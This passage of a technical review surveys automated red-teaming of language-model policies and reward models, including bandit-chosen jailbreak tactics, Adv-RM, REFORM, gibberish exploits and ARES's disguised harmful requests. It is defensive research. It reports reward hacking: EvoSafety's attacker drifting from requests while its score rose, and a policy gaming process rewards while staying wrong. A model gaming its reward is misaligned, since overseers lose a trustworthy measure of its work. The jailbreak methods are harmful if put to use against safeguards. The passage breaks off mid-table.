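Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's parameters directly in response to the score. Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker when a toxicity classifier flagged the target's reply. An attacker trained this way tends to settle on nearly identical prompts, as Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A general classifier also provides a poor reward signal when the attacker has many different goals.

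Their solution, developed at OpenAI, separates the choice of goal from the attack. A language model first writes a long list of specific goals, or extracts them from existing data. Each goal comes with a criterion, and during training a language model reads the target's answer and estimates the probability that it meets that criterion. For harmful content, the attacker's reward for success is the average of this probability and a score from OpenAI's moderation classifier:

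$$R_{\text{success}}(y)=0.5\,R_{\text{criterion}}(y)+0.5\,R_{\text{moderation}}(y).$$

Suppose the goal is a fraud plan and the target replies with an insult. The insult might score 0.9 on the moderation classifier and 0.1 on the criterion, for a reward of 0.5. A usable plan that scored 0.9 on both would receive a reward of 0.9. The attacker is therefore rewarded more for achieving the specific goal than for getting just any offensive reply.

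Specific goals alone did not produce enough variety, because the attacker still relied on a small set of tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and added a reward for using a different style. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) loosen the attacker's objective to allow more variety, and report that this also makes the attacker less prone to over-optimise its reward. The reward in OpenAI's method comes from the criterion and the moderation classifier, so this search also does not test the reward model used to train the target.

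### Newer attackers

Developers have replaced the models that the 2022 to 2024 methods were tested on, so those methods are now mostly of historical interest as attacks, but their successors keep the same loop. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which instructions to give an attacker model whose parameters stay fixed. Each instruction combines a harmful request with one or more tactics, drawn from public collections of about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million combinations, and adding a second tactic raises the number into the trillions.

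A contextual bandit chooses among them. This algorithm picks one option at a time, receives the result for that option only, and uses the features and results of past options to predict the value of new ones. Here it is a neural network with about 2,200 parameters. In each trial, it evaluates 500 random combinations, represented so that texts with similar meanings have similar features. For each combination, it computes an expected success $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, then draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. It sends the combination with the highest draw to the attacker. Llama Guard 2 rates the target's answer, and the network updates on that rating.

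Drawing at random keeps the bandit from choosing only options that have already worked. An unfamiliar option with $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.3$ is chosen over a well-tested one with $\mu=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.05$ about a quarter of the time. A single setting controls how much the bandit explores by widening or narrowing the uncertainty.

Over 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time, an exploratory bandit 15.5%, and an aggressive bandit 45.0%. The aggressive bandit's successes were more alike, however, and the exploratory bandit covered more distinct requests (1,321 against 1,052). Some of the learning also carried over between models. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral 7B, a weaker model, succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama 3 70B with no further training.

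The method also scored 93.4% against Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method tested. The 93.4% figure allows up to 150 attempts per request. A policy that gave way on 2% of independent attempts would fail about 95% of requests, so the score is evidence that a persistent attacker usually succeeds, but it gives little information about how often the policy fails on a single attempt. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may have made scoring errors in both directions. They used a different classifier for the HarmBench results, and the target's reward model had no role in scoring either set of results.

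In all of these methods, the target stays fixed during the search. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead train the attacker and the policy, which they call the defender, at the same time. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request, the defender answers, and a language model judge compares pairs of results. The defender should help with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

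The attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Paulus and colleagues chose this objective over a zero-sum game, in which the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly, because an attacker could win that game by provoking gibberish. The judge also checks that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

AdvGame reduced the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5 7B from 31.6% to 4.7%. For PAIR, an attack that adapts to its target, the rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. Training the attacker lowered the success rate on another set of adversarial prompts to 8.5%, compared with 16.6% when the attacker had learned only the output format. AdvGame also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with benign prompts from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test, although its compliance on XSTest rose slightly.

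AdvGame has no separately trained reward model. Instead, the judge supplies the preferences that train the defender. The attacker is not rewarded for exposing the judge's mistakes. If the judge misclassifies a harmful answer from the defender as a good deflection, training makes the defender more likely to repeat the answer and the attacker less likely to repeat the prompt that revealed the error.

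### When the attacker fools the scorer

A search can also fail in the opposite way, when the scorer flags harm that isn't there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, observed this while developing EvoSafety, which alternates between training an attacker and a separate defensive model. Their scorer, Qwen3Guard, rates the target's answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, for a reward of 0, ½ or 1. When they rewarded the attacker for this rating alone, its reward kept rising while its prompts gradually lost the intent of the original requests. One request was for someone's social security number, but the attacker's final prompt contained only rules for formatting a response.

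The attacker was reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues think it overfitted to the scorer, which gave high ratings even when a prompt did not reliably produce harmful answers. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought the attacker was steadily improving.

EvoSafety's remedy is to pay the reward only if the attacker's prompt $a$ is similar enough to the original request $q$:

$$R_A=\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(a,q)>\tau\big]\cdot R_{\text{judge}}(q,y).$$

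Here $\tau$ is the required similarity, and the bracket equals 1 if the prompt passes and 0 if it does not. Because the test uses only the prompt, it can run before the target answers. It keeps the attacker on the subject, but the scorer can still misjudge the answer to a prompt that passes.

Some difference between the judges' scores remained after the fix. Averaged over the targets, EvoSafety's attacker had a success rate of 92.8% when scored by Qwen3Guard and 86.3% when scored by GPT-4.1. For one rival attack, the rates were 75.4% and 40.9%. That attack was not trained against Qwen3Guard, so overfitting cannot explain the whole difference.

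Mehrabi and colleagues tested FLIRT's sensitivity to scorer errors by randomly flipping some of the classifiers' labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, the scoring rule still succeeded 77.6% of the time against Stable Diffusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can't learn to exploit random flips the way it can a consistent error. EvoSafety's attacker apparently did learn to exploit a consistent error.

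AdvGame offers some evidence that how the judge scores answers matters too. When the judge rated answers one at a time instead of comparing two, the reward curves looked better, though curves from different judges are not strictly comparable. But the attack success rate on HarmBench's adversarial prompts rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Paulus and colleagues think this suggests that single ratings are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that this always holds.

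### What a successful attack leaves open

Even if the scorer correctly identifies a harmful answer, the answer could be a failure of the policy alone or of both the policy and the reward model. Training with the existing reward model would reduce policy-only failures but make joint failures worse. The red-teaming log records both as the same kind of success.

A developer with access to the reward model could check afterwards whether it also fails on these prompts, by comparing its scores for each harmful answer and a refusal. Outsiders usually can't, because developers seldom publish their reward models. The check would also cover only the prompts that the search kept. If the scorer misses a harmful answer, the search treats the attack as a failure and discards the prompt. When the scorer and the reward model make the same mistakes, the search is therefore likely to discard prompts that defeat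 both the policy and the reward model.

The distinction matters when someone uses the findings to repair the policy. Fine-tuning the policy on safe answers to the successful prompts leaves the reward model unchanged, so a later round of RLHF could bring back a joint failure. Liang and colleagues compare safety training on their own data with training on data from FLIRT, Ferret and APRT, and they class all three methods as attacks on the policy alone. A prompt from any of the three shows that the policy can fail, but not whether further RLHF would correct the failure or reinforce it.

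## Searching for answers that the reward model wrongly approves

Whether further RLHF would correct a harmful answer depends on how the reward model scores it, so red-teamers also have to look for errors in the scores. To do this, they have to supply an answer along with the prompt. Most of these attacks take prompts from an ordinary dataset and vary only the answers.

A high score is not an error in itself, since good answers should score high. The attacker therefore needs an outside standard of quality. Write $q(x,y)$ for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by that standard. The attacker looks for a bad answer $y_b$ and a better answer $y_g$ to the same prompt such that

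$$r(x,y_b) > r(x,y_g) \quad\text{while}\quad q(x,y_b) < q(x,y_g).$$

Human raters could provide the standard, but a search may produce many thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Researchers therefore guide the search with a substitute standard that takes less human effort, and ask raters to check only a sample of the results, if any. The substitute limits which errors the search can find.

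### Answers that divide two reward models

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to judge whether the target reward model wrongly approves an answer. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker language model to write answers that the target, $r_1$, scores high and the second reward model, $r_2$, scores low.

The simplest objective would reward any disagreement between the two. But two reward models can agree that an answer is good and still disagree about how good it is, and such an answer exposes no error. The attacker's reward is therefore

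$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the prompt. The second line applies to answers that don't beat this average, and its penalty $C$ is large enough to make failing always worse than passing. The paper's appendix sets $C$ to −25, which works only if $C$ is added, so the sign is probably wrong in either the formula or the appendix. The team rescaled both reward models to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

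Suppose $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is 25 and the threshold is 0. An answer that both models score at 1 gives the attacker a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. An answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 gives 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. If the target's score drops to −0.5, the reward is −25.5, whatever the second model's score. Once an answer passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point therefore adds ten times as much reward as raising the target's score by one point.

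A filter then keeps answers from the whole training run if the target scores them above the threshold and their $r_1-\lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If the starting model's values were normally distributed, about 2.5% of its answers would pass the second test.

The team checked whether disagreement indicates poor quality by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was close to zero (−0.05) among the starting model's ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore informative mainly when it is extreme, which supports using a strict filter. In the same setting, 93% of attacks succeeded under a strict definition that required a gold score near the bottom of the range for ordinary answers.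 The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

For a more realistic test, the team attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the target ranked the attacker's answer above the other one and the evaluator ranked it below.

| Target reward model | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
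|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four people rated 50 samples per method, so the two lower human figures have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The same raters judged two simpler attacks, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that ran RLHF for three times the duration that gave the best results. Neither succeeded more than 24% of the time on any target.

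The gap between 83% and 24% for the 70B model is hard to explain as noise. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool the judges too. The Llama judge and this reward model come from the same model family, so they may make some of the same errors, though the study did not test this. The scoring rule could also have lowered the figure, because a judge's preference counted only if it held when the two answers swapped places. For the 340B model, however, Llama's figure was slightly above the human one.

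Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model overlapped weakly with the others, but attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron models. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each new reward model. The weak transfer also helps explain why the method works, since a second reward model is a useful standard only if it has different flaws. Adv-RM is not designed to find answers that both models wrongly approve, a limitation that the team acknowledges.

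The answers the attacker finds can also serve as training data. The team added about 1,000 preference pairs with the attacker's answer as rejected and an above-average ordinary answer as chosen, then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two such rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike.

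With the hardened reward model, RLHF kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. In the experiments with a gold model, peak quality rose only a little, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The 672 hours went to training three reward models at 32 hours each, and two attackers and one final policy at 192 hours each.

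### Steering an answer token by token

Most of the extra compute that Adv-RM needs goes to training an attacker. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which avoids reinforcement learning by using the reward model under test to steer each answer as it is written. REFORM looks for false negatives, which are good answers that score below a bad one, and false positives, which are bad answers that score above a good one.

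REFORM uses the policy that proposes the words as a standard outside the reward model. To find false negatives, it uses a policy aligned with the human preferences, whose answers should mostly be good. To find false positives, it uses a policy trained on the same preferences reversed, whose answers should mostly be bad.

REFORM builds the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and uses the reward model to score the unfinished answer with each one added. It favours the token with the lowest score when searching for a false negative and the one with the highest score when searching for a false positive. Reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones only roughly predict the final score.

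Following the score alone can produce incoherent text, so a second term is meant to favour tokens that the policy considers likely. For false negatives, the published rule chooses the token $v$ that gives

$$\arg\min_{v}\;\big[\,r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big],$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\alpha$ sets the weight of fluency. The plus sign has the opposite effect from the one intended. Take two tokens that both lead to a score of 1, with probabilities of 50% and 1% under the policy, and let $\alpha = 1$. Their logarithms are −0.69 and −4.61, so the sums are 0.31 and −3.61, and the rule picks the unlikely token. With a minus sign the values are 1.69 and 5.61, and the rule picks the likely one. The code in the paper's appendix reverses the reward and then adds the token's likelihood, which agrees with the minus sign. The error therefore appears to be in the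 printed formula and not in the experiments. The rule for false positives maximises its sum, so there the plus sign is correct.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models trained on two safety preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless and PKU BeaverTails. They compared it with random rewording and with prompting a language model to change particular attributes of an answer. REFORM was better at finding false negatives, but the simpler methods did about as well at finding false positives. Considering ten or more tokens at each step instead of five turned up more false positives, though the text became harder to read.

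In one false negative, a refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank was full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scored it −1.21, while an answer describing how to carry out the attack scored 2.08. This error may do little harm if the policy can also write a clean refusal. A more worrying error was a false positive in which a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the answer raters had chosen scored 3.38.

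In both examples, however, the chosen answer was also harmful. The raters were choosing between two harmful answers, so the preference label shows only which one they judged less bad. A red-teamer who assumes that a dataset's chosen answers are safe will therefore misread some results. An answer that outscores a chosen one may only have outscored another harmful answer, which doesn't show whether it would also outscore a refusal.

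To repair the reward model, REFORM generates variants of the 5% of training pairs that the model ranks most confidently, labels them correctly and trains a new reward model on the enlarged set, which is about 10% bigger than the original. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers in four ways, by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the new reward model's accuracy less than the original's, although the new model did slightly worse with capitals. It was also more robust than a model trained with a rival method, which used about seven times as much data in total.

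Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These differences are small for a test of 512 pairs. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone takes less compute, but it cut accuracy to 51.5%, which is about chance. The original reward models misranked about a third of ordinary pairs, so testing on ordinary pairs also finds errors.

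### Searching outside natural language

Adv-RM and REFORM both produce text that a language model would plausibly write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with a method called TOMPA. A language model writes each token as a number that stands for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. TOMPA changes which entry each number stands for before the reward model receives the text, so the attacker's fluent sentence becomes nonsense.

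One version of the attack shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other takes token numbers from an attacker in one model family and looks them up in another family's vocabulary, where they mean something else. In both versions the substitution stays fixed, and GRPO trains the attacker, without a KL penalty, on the scores that the garbled text receives. The attack needs only the target's scores, not its parameters or a second reward model to indicate quality. The garbled text is compared with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, which any reader would prefer.

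The attacks targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first in the RewardBench 2 evaluation. The table gives average scores on 100 test prompts and, in brackets, the share of attacks that outscored GPT-5's answer. The scores are comparable only within a column.

| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
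|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| TOMPA, another model's vocabulary | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

One attacker, asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama-based reward model scored this output 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

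The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models do not score all gibberish highly. Shuffling alone does not produce high scores either. Before training, the shuffled attacker's text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model and outscored GPT-5 about 1% of the time. The high scores came from particular patterns that reinforcement learning found. Some of these worked only at full length, so a test that scored only short excerpts would have missed them. When Zhang and colleagues cut the answers from one version of the attack to 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was above 30.

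### Which exploits can reach the policy

The attackers in these studies wrote answers to expose reward errors, but an RLHF policy may never write anything similar. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Gibberish starts from an extremely low probability, so it may remain unlikely even if its reward is high.

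TOMPA's best attack scored 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. At $\beta = 1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the gibberish by about $2.6\times10^{11}$ relative to good answers. But even if the reference model gave each of the text's 2,048 tokens a one-in-ten chance, which is generous for gibberish, the whole text would have a probability of $10^{-2048}$. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.01$ raises the factor to about $10^{1142}$, which still leaves odds of around $10^{-906}$. Even a billion billion gibberish texts that scored equally well would add only 18 to the exponent. On these assumptions, a single text of this kind would become more likely than ordinary answers only if $\beta$ fell below about 0.006.

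Pathmanathan and Huang use the same reasoning to defend their repair. Their new reward model gives more credit to good answers that contain misspellings and other flaws. They argue that this should not teach a policy to write badly, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a base model that rarely makes such mistakes.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy writes whatever scores highest, however unlikely that answer was at the start of training. But a real policy learns only from answers it samples. TOMPA's attacker had no penalty, and the substitution made its first answers gibberish. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text, so it would need to sample gradually higher-scoring answers that move away from fluent text. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this would happen in RLHF without the substitution. Their result shows how wrong the reward model's scores can be, but not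 that an ordinary policy would learn to exploit them.

Fluent errors are easier to find. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of the answer as a whole. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using these scores as the only reward. The rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1 while fewer than 4% of the final answers were correct. Such problems are hard for a model this small, so low accuracy alone would not be surprising, but accuracy stagnated while the reward became nearly perfect.

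The team attributed about 43% of the gain in reward to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, while another encouraged very short answers that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing. Both behaviors emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning, without an unusual attack.

Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the score, to search for strings of tokens that would raise the score of faulty reasoning. A 100-token string raised the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised scores from 0.31 to 0.92 when added to solutions of problems not used in the search. The score from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same series rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The search failed completely on a Qwen model of similar size, possibly because that model scored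 each solution by its worst step, so improving one step was not enough.

Fluent exploits are also more dangerous than gibberish because they can contain usable harmful instructions, such as a plan for defrauding a bank. Adv-RM's attackers started from an ordinary chat model, and some of their exploits, such as answers without punctuation, differ only slightly from what a policy already writes. But none of the weaknesses that Bukharin and colleagues describe involved harmful content. They show that reward models approve poor answers, and a separate search would be needed to find out whether the same models approve dangerous ones.

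### Small edits to a rejected answer

Another attack starts with an answer that people have already rejected and edits it until the reward model scores it higher than the answer they chose. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to reward models and to two types of model used in search engines, since all of them give a text a single score. The attack uses the existing preference label to judge whether the reward model is wrong, so it needs no definition of harm.

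The experiments used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 whose answers every reward model in the comparison ranked correctly. Each prompt had three rejected answers. The search tried 256 edited versions at each step, kept the best 16 and continued for up to 512 steps. The edits were random changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by gradients, or word swaps that a language model scored as plausible. A separate attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer and succeeded if the answer's score rose at all.

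Tamber and colleagues then trained reward models to resist these attacks. Their combined method adds a penalty whenever a random edit, a gradient-guided swap or an inserted sentence raises a score, and trains the model on slightly disturbed versions of its internal word representations. The results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model were as follows.

| Attack | Success without adversarial training | Success after combined training |
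|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The attacks that still succeeded took more work. The average number of random edits, counting failed attacks as 512, rose from 98 to 276. Protection against one attack did not always extend to another. The strongest training against random edits alone cut their success rate to 29.7%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 95.0% of the time.

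The last figure calls for some caution because plausible swaps can change an answer's meaning. In one published example, the edits turned the end of a set of harmful instructions into a statement that such content is illegal. The earlier steps were still harmful, but the answer may have deserved part of its higher score. The test keeps the original label however much the text changes, so it counts this case as a full success.

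A low success rate can also mislead, because the search may have been weak. For one of the search-engine models, the success rate of a smaller search with random edits fell from 72% to 9% after adversarial training, but that of the full search fell only from 99.7% to 78%. Reports of a reward model's robustness therefore mean little unless they state the size of the search used to test it.

The combined training also had a modest effect on RLHF. With a reward model of 8 billion parameters and $\beta = 0.02$, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The first policy also stayed closer to the reference model, apparently because it found fewer high-scoring answers far from its starting point, as one would expect if the reward model had fewer errors to exploit.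 At $\beta = 0.01$ the lead was smaller, 46.3% to 42.6%.

### Why benchmark rank does not measure robustness

A benchmark estimates how often a reward model errs on a fixed sample of answers, while an optimiser searches for the answers on which it errs. If a reward model misjudges one answer in 10,000, a benchmark of 2,000 answers has about an 82% chance of containing none of the misjudged ones. A search that tried 100,000 answers at random would find ten on average, and a search guided by the reward model's score would usually find them sooner.

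A developer who compared reward models only by their benchmark scores could miss large gains in robustness. Adv-RM's training stopped the attack and let RLHF run stably for two to three times as long, but it raised the reward model's RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0. The score on the benchmark's safety portion fell from 85.4 to 85.1. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, combined training made the 3-billion-parameter model much harder to fool with random edits, while its average benchmark accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

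Harder benchmarks reveal some of the missed errors. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. Most pairs are matched in length and style. The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps in legal reasoning and polished writing that hides a mistake. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

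Reward models did much worse on some types of flaw than they did on average. When the flaw was a lack of appropriate caveats, one reward model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. This fits the finding by Fein and colleagues that reward models penalise expressions of uncertainty. Larger models did not always score higher. One with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9% overall, below one with 3 billion (82.8%) and another with 8 billion (84.1%).

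Liu and colleagues repaired some of these errors without retraining. For each reward model, they took the three or four professional-domain flaws it handled worst, estimated the directions in its internal state that separated flawed answers from sound ones, and removed those directions from the score calculation. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21.1 points on average. The method needs examples of a flaw, so it only works on flaws a developer has already found.

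A fixed set of pairs also cannot adapt to the reward model under test, so a model can rank high on a benchmark and still be easy to fool. Tamber and colleagues attacked the Llama-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and random edits succeeded in 86%, 57% and 84% of cases, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked first on RewardBench 2 and preferred TOMPA's gibberish to GPT-5's answers. A developer choosing by benchmark rank would have picked it over the 3-billion-parameter version, which was harder to fool with every attack in the test.

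## Searching for prompts that defeat both at once

A search for joint failures has to vary the prompt, as attacks on the policy do, and also supply answers for the reward model to score. ARES uses one attacker model for both jobs. Liang and colleagues ran it on a small pipeline whose policy was Qwen3-1.7B after an ordinary round of RLHF for helpfulness. The reward model was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series that Skywork trained on 26 million preference pairs. This reward model scores 93.4 on RewardBench, which is good by the usual measure. The attacker was a version of Qwen3 8B that outside developers had altered to rarely refuse. During the search, ARES changes only the ingredients it gives the attacker, not any model's parameters.

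### One attempt, step by step

Each attack combines four components, and ARES sorts the options for each one into categories.

| Component | What it sets | Number of categories | Example of a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The kind of harm | 6 | Deception and manipulation |
| Persona | Who the user claims to be | 10 | Professional and legal |
| Goal | The task that the user requests | 8 | Information and knowledge |
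| Tactic | The pretext for the request | 12 | Education and analysis |

The categories alone allow 5,760 combinations, and each category contains more specific instances. Suppose the search draws fraud as the topic, an auditor as the persona, explaining a process as the goal and a case study as the tactic. From these, the attacker writes two versions of the same request, one openly harmful and one phrased as a routine professional message of 100 to 200 words. For the second version, the attacker's instructions forbid words such as "policy" and "prohibited" that might make the policy refuse. The attacker also writes two answers, one that carries out the request and one that is safe.

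ARES then keeps only the prompts that ShieldGemma, a classifier for harmful content, labels as harmful. This removes requests that became harmless in the rewriting, which the policy would be right to answer. But it also removes prompts disguised well enough that ShieldGemma misses the harm, and the policy and the reward model might well have missed it too.

The policy answers the prompts that remain, and a judge rates each answer from 0 to 5. A clear refusal gets 0, a vague reply without usable guidance gets 1, and a reply with some of the steps gets 2. Complete instructions get 3 or more, with higher scores the less expertise a criminal would need to follow them. The judge is told that the policy should not have complied, so it rates only how fully the policy complied. If ShieldGemma fails to remove an innocent request, the judge will tend to count a helpful reply as a failure.

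Meanwhile, the reward model scores the attacker's two answers. Suppose the judge rates the policy's answer 4, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 20 and the safe one 15. ARES records a joint failure because both models have failed. If the policy had refused, with the same reward model scores, ARES would have recorded a reward-only failure. If the policy had complied but the reward model had scored the harmful answer 10, ARES would have recorded a policy-only failure.

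### Why the attacker also writes the answers

When the policy refuses, the reward model has no harmful answer to score. It may score the refusal highly, but that doesn't show how it would have scored a fraud plan. A search that scored only the policy's answers would therefore miss every reward-only failure. ARES can test the reward model whatever the policy does, because it compares the reward model's scores for the prewritten harmful answer and the safe answer.

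The comparison depends on the quality of both answers. The judge rates the policy's answer, but Liang and colleagues describe no similar check on the attacker's. An 8-billion-parameter attacker will sometimes write a confused or half-hearted harmful answer, and the reward model makes only a minor error if it scores that answer highly.

Style could also distort the comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for the reward model that ARES attacks on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. The model picked the better answer 92.1% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, but only 67.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. A detailed fraud plan will usually look more elaborate than a short refusal, so some of the errors that ARES finds may come from a bias toward detail rather than a failure to recognise fraud. The policy would still learn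 from these errors, but a developer might repair them differently.

Another difficulty is that the attacker's harmful answer is not the one the policy writes. Liang and colleagues define a joint failure as one in which the reward model gives a high score to the policy's output, and their description of the repair data also refers to the policy's harmful outputs. But the scoring step they describe covers only the attacker's two answers. Scoring the attacker's harmful answer can give a different result from scoring the policy's, as in this example, where the safe answer scores 15 and the policy complies in both cases.

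| Score of the attacker's harmful answer | Score of the policy's harmful answer | Result using the attacker's answer | Result using the policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Joint failure | Policy-only failure |
| 10 | 18 | Policy-only failure | Joint failure |

In the first case, further RLHF would make the policy's answer less likely, although the reward model has a flaw that another answer could exploit. The second case is more dangerous because RLHF would keep reinforcing what the policy already writes, and a test with only the attacker's answer would not reveal any problem with the reward model. Scoring all three answers would distinguish these cases but require one more pass through the reward model. ARES may do this in practice, since its definition of a joint failure requires it, but the published procedure omits this step.

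### How successes steer the search

ARES draws each component in two stages. It picks a category using one set of weights, then an instance within that category using another. For the first 500 rounds it samples uniformly. After this warm-up, each successful attack raises the weights of the instances that went into it. Write $w$ for an instance's weight, $s$ for the judge's rating and $r$ for the reward model's score. The new weight is

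$$w'=\min\left(w\left[1+0.2\cdot\frac{s}{5}+0.2\cdot\min\left(\frac{r}{40},\,1\right)\right],\;0.15\right).$$

ARES then rescales the weights of all the instances in the category so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose an instance has a weight of 0.05 and is used in an attack where the judge's rating was 4 and the reward was 20. The judge's term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the reward term is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The multiplier of 1.26 raises the weight to 0.063. The weights now add up to 1.013, so rescaling lowers this one to about 0.062 and every other weight in the category by about 1.3%. ARES has no separate penalty for failed attempts, so an instance loses weight only when others gain it.

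The category's weight also rises, on the assumption that if one kind of fraud works, related kinds probably will too. Suppose the category is one of six equally weighted topics and its weight grows by the same factor of 1.26, from 0.167 to 0.201 after rescaling. The chance of drawing the successful instance is the product of the two weights, so it rises by about 50%. Another instance in the same category becomes about 19% more likely to be drawn, even though the search has no direct evidence about it. Instances in the other five categories become about 4% less likely.

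That example assumes a rule for categories, because Liang and colleagues give the formula only for instances. The category rule can't be exactly the same, because each of the six topic categories starts at 0.167. This is above the cap of 0.15, so a success would lower the category's weight instead of raising it. The same problem would arise within any category that has six or fewer instances.

The cap and the coefficient of 0.2 are both meant to keep the search from settling on a few instances. The team tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1, the search was slow to concentrate on productive areas, and at 0.3 it risked collapsing onto a few instances despite the cap.

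### Adding the two scores or multiplying them

The update adds a term for the policy's failure to a term for the reward model's failure, so an attack can be reinforced without defeating both models. The multiplier is 1.2 if the policy gives the worst possible answer and the reward model scores it 0, or if the policy refuses outright and the reward is 40 or more. It reaches its maximum of 1.4 only when both models fail completely.

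A search meant purely for joint failures could multiply the two scores instead:

$$1+0.4\cdot\frac{s}{5}\cdot\min\left(\frac{r}{40},\,1\right).$$

This rule has the same maximum but gives nothing for the failure of one model alone.

| Outcome | Judge's rating | Reward | Multiplier when adding (ARES) | Multiplier when multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
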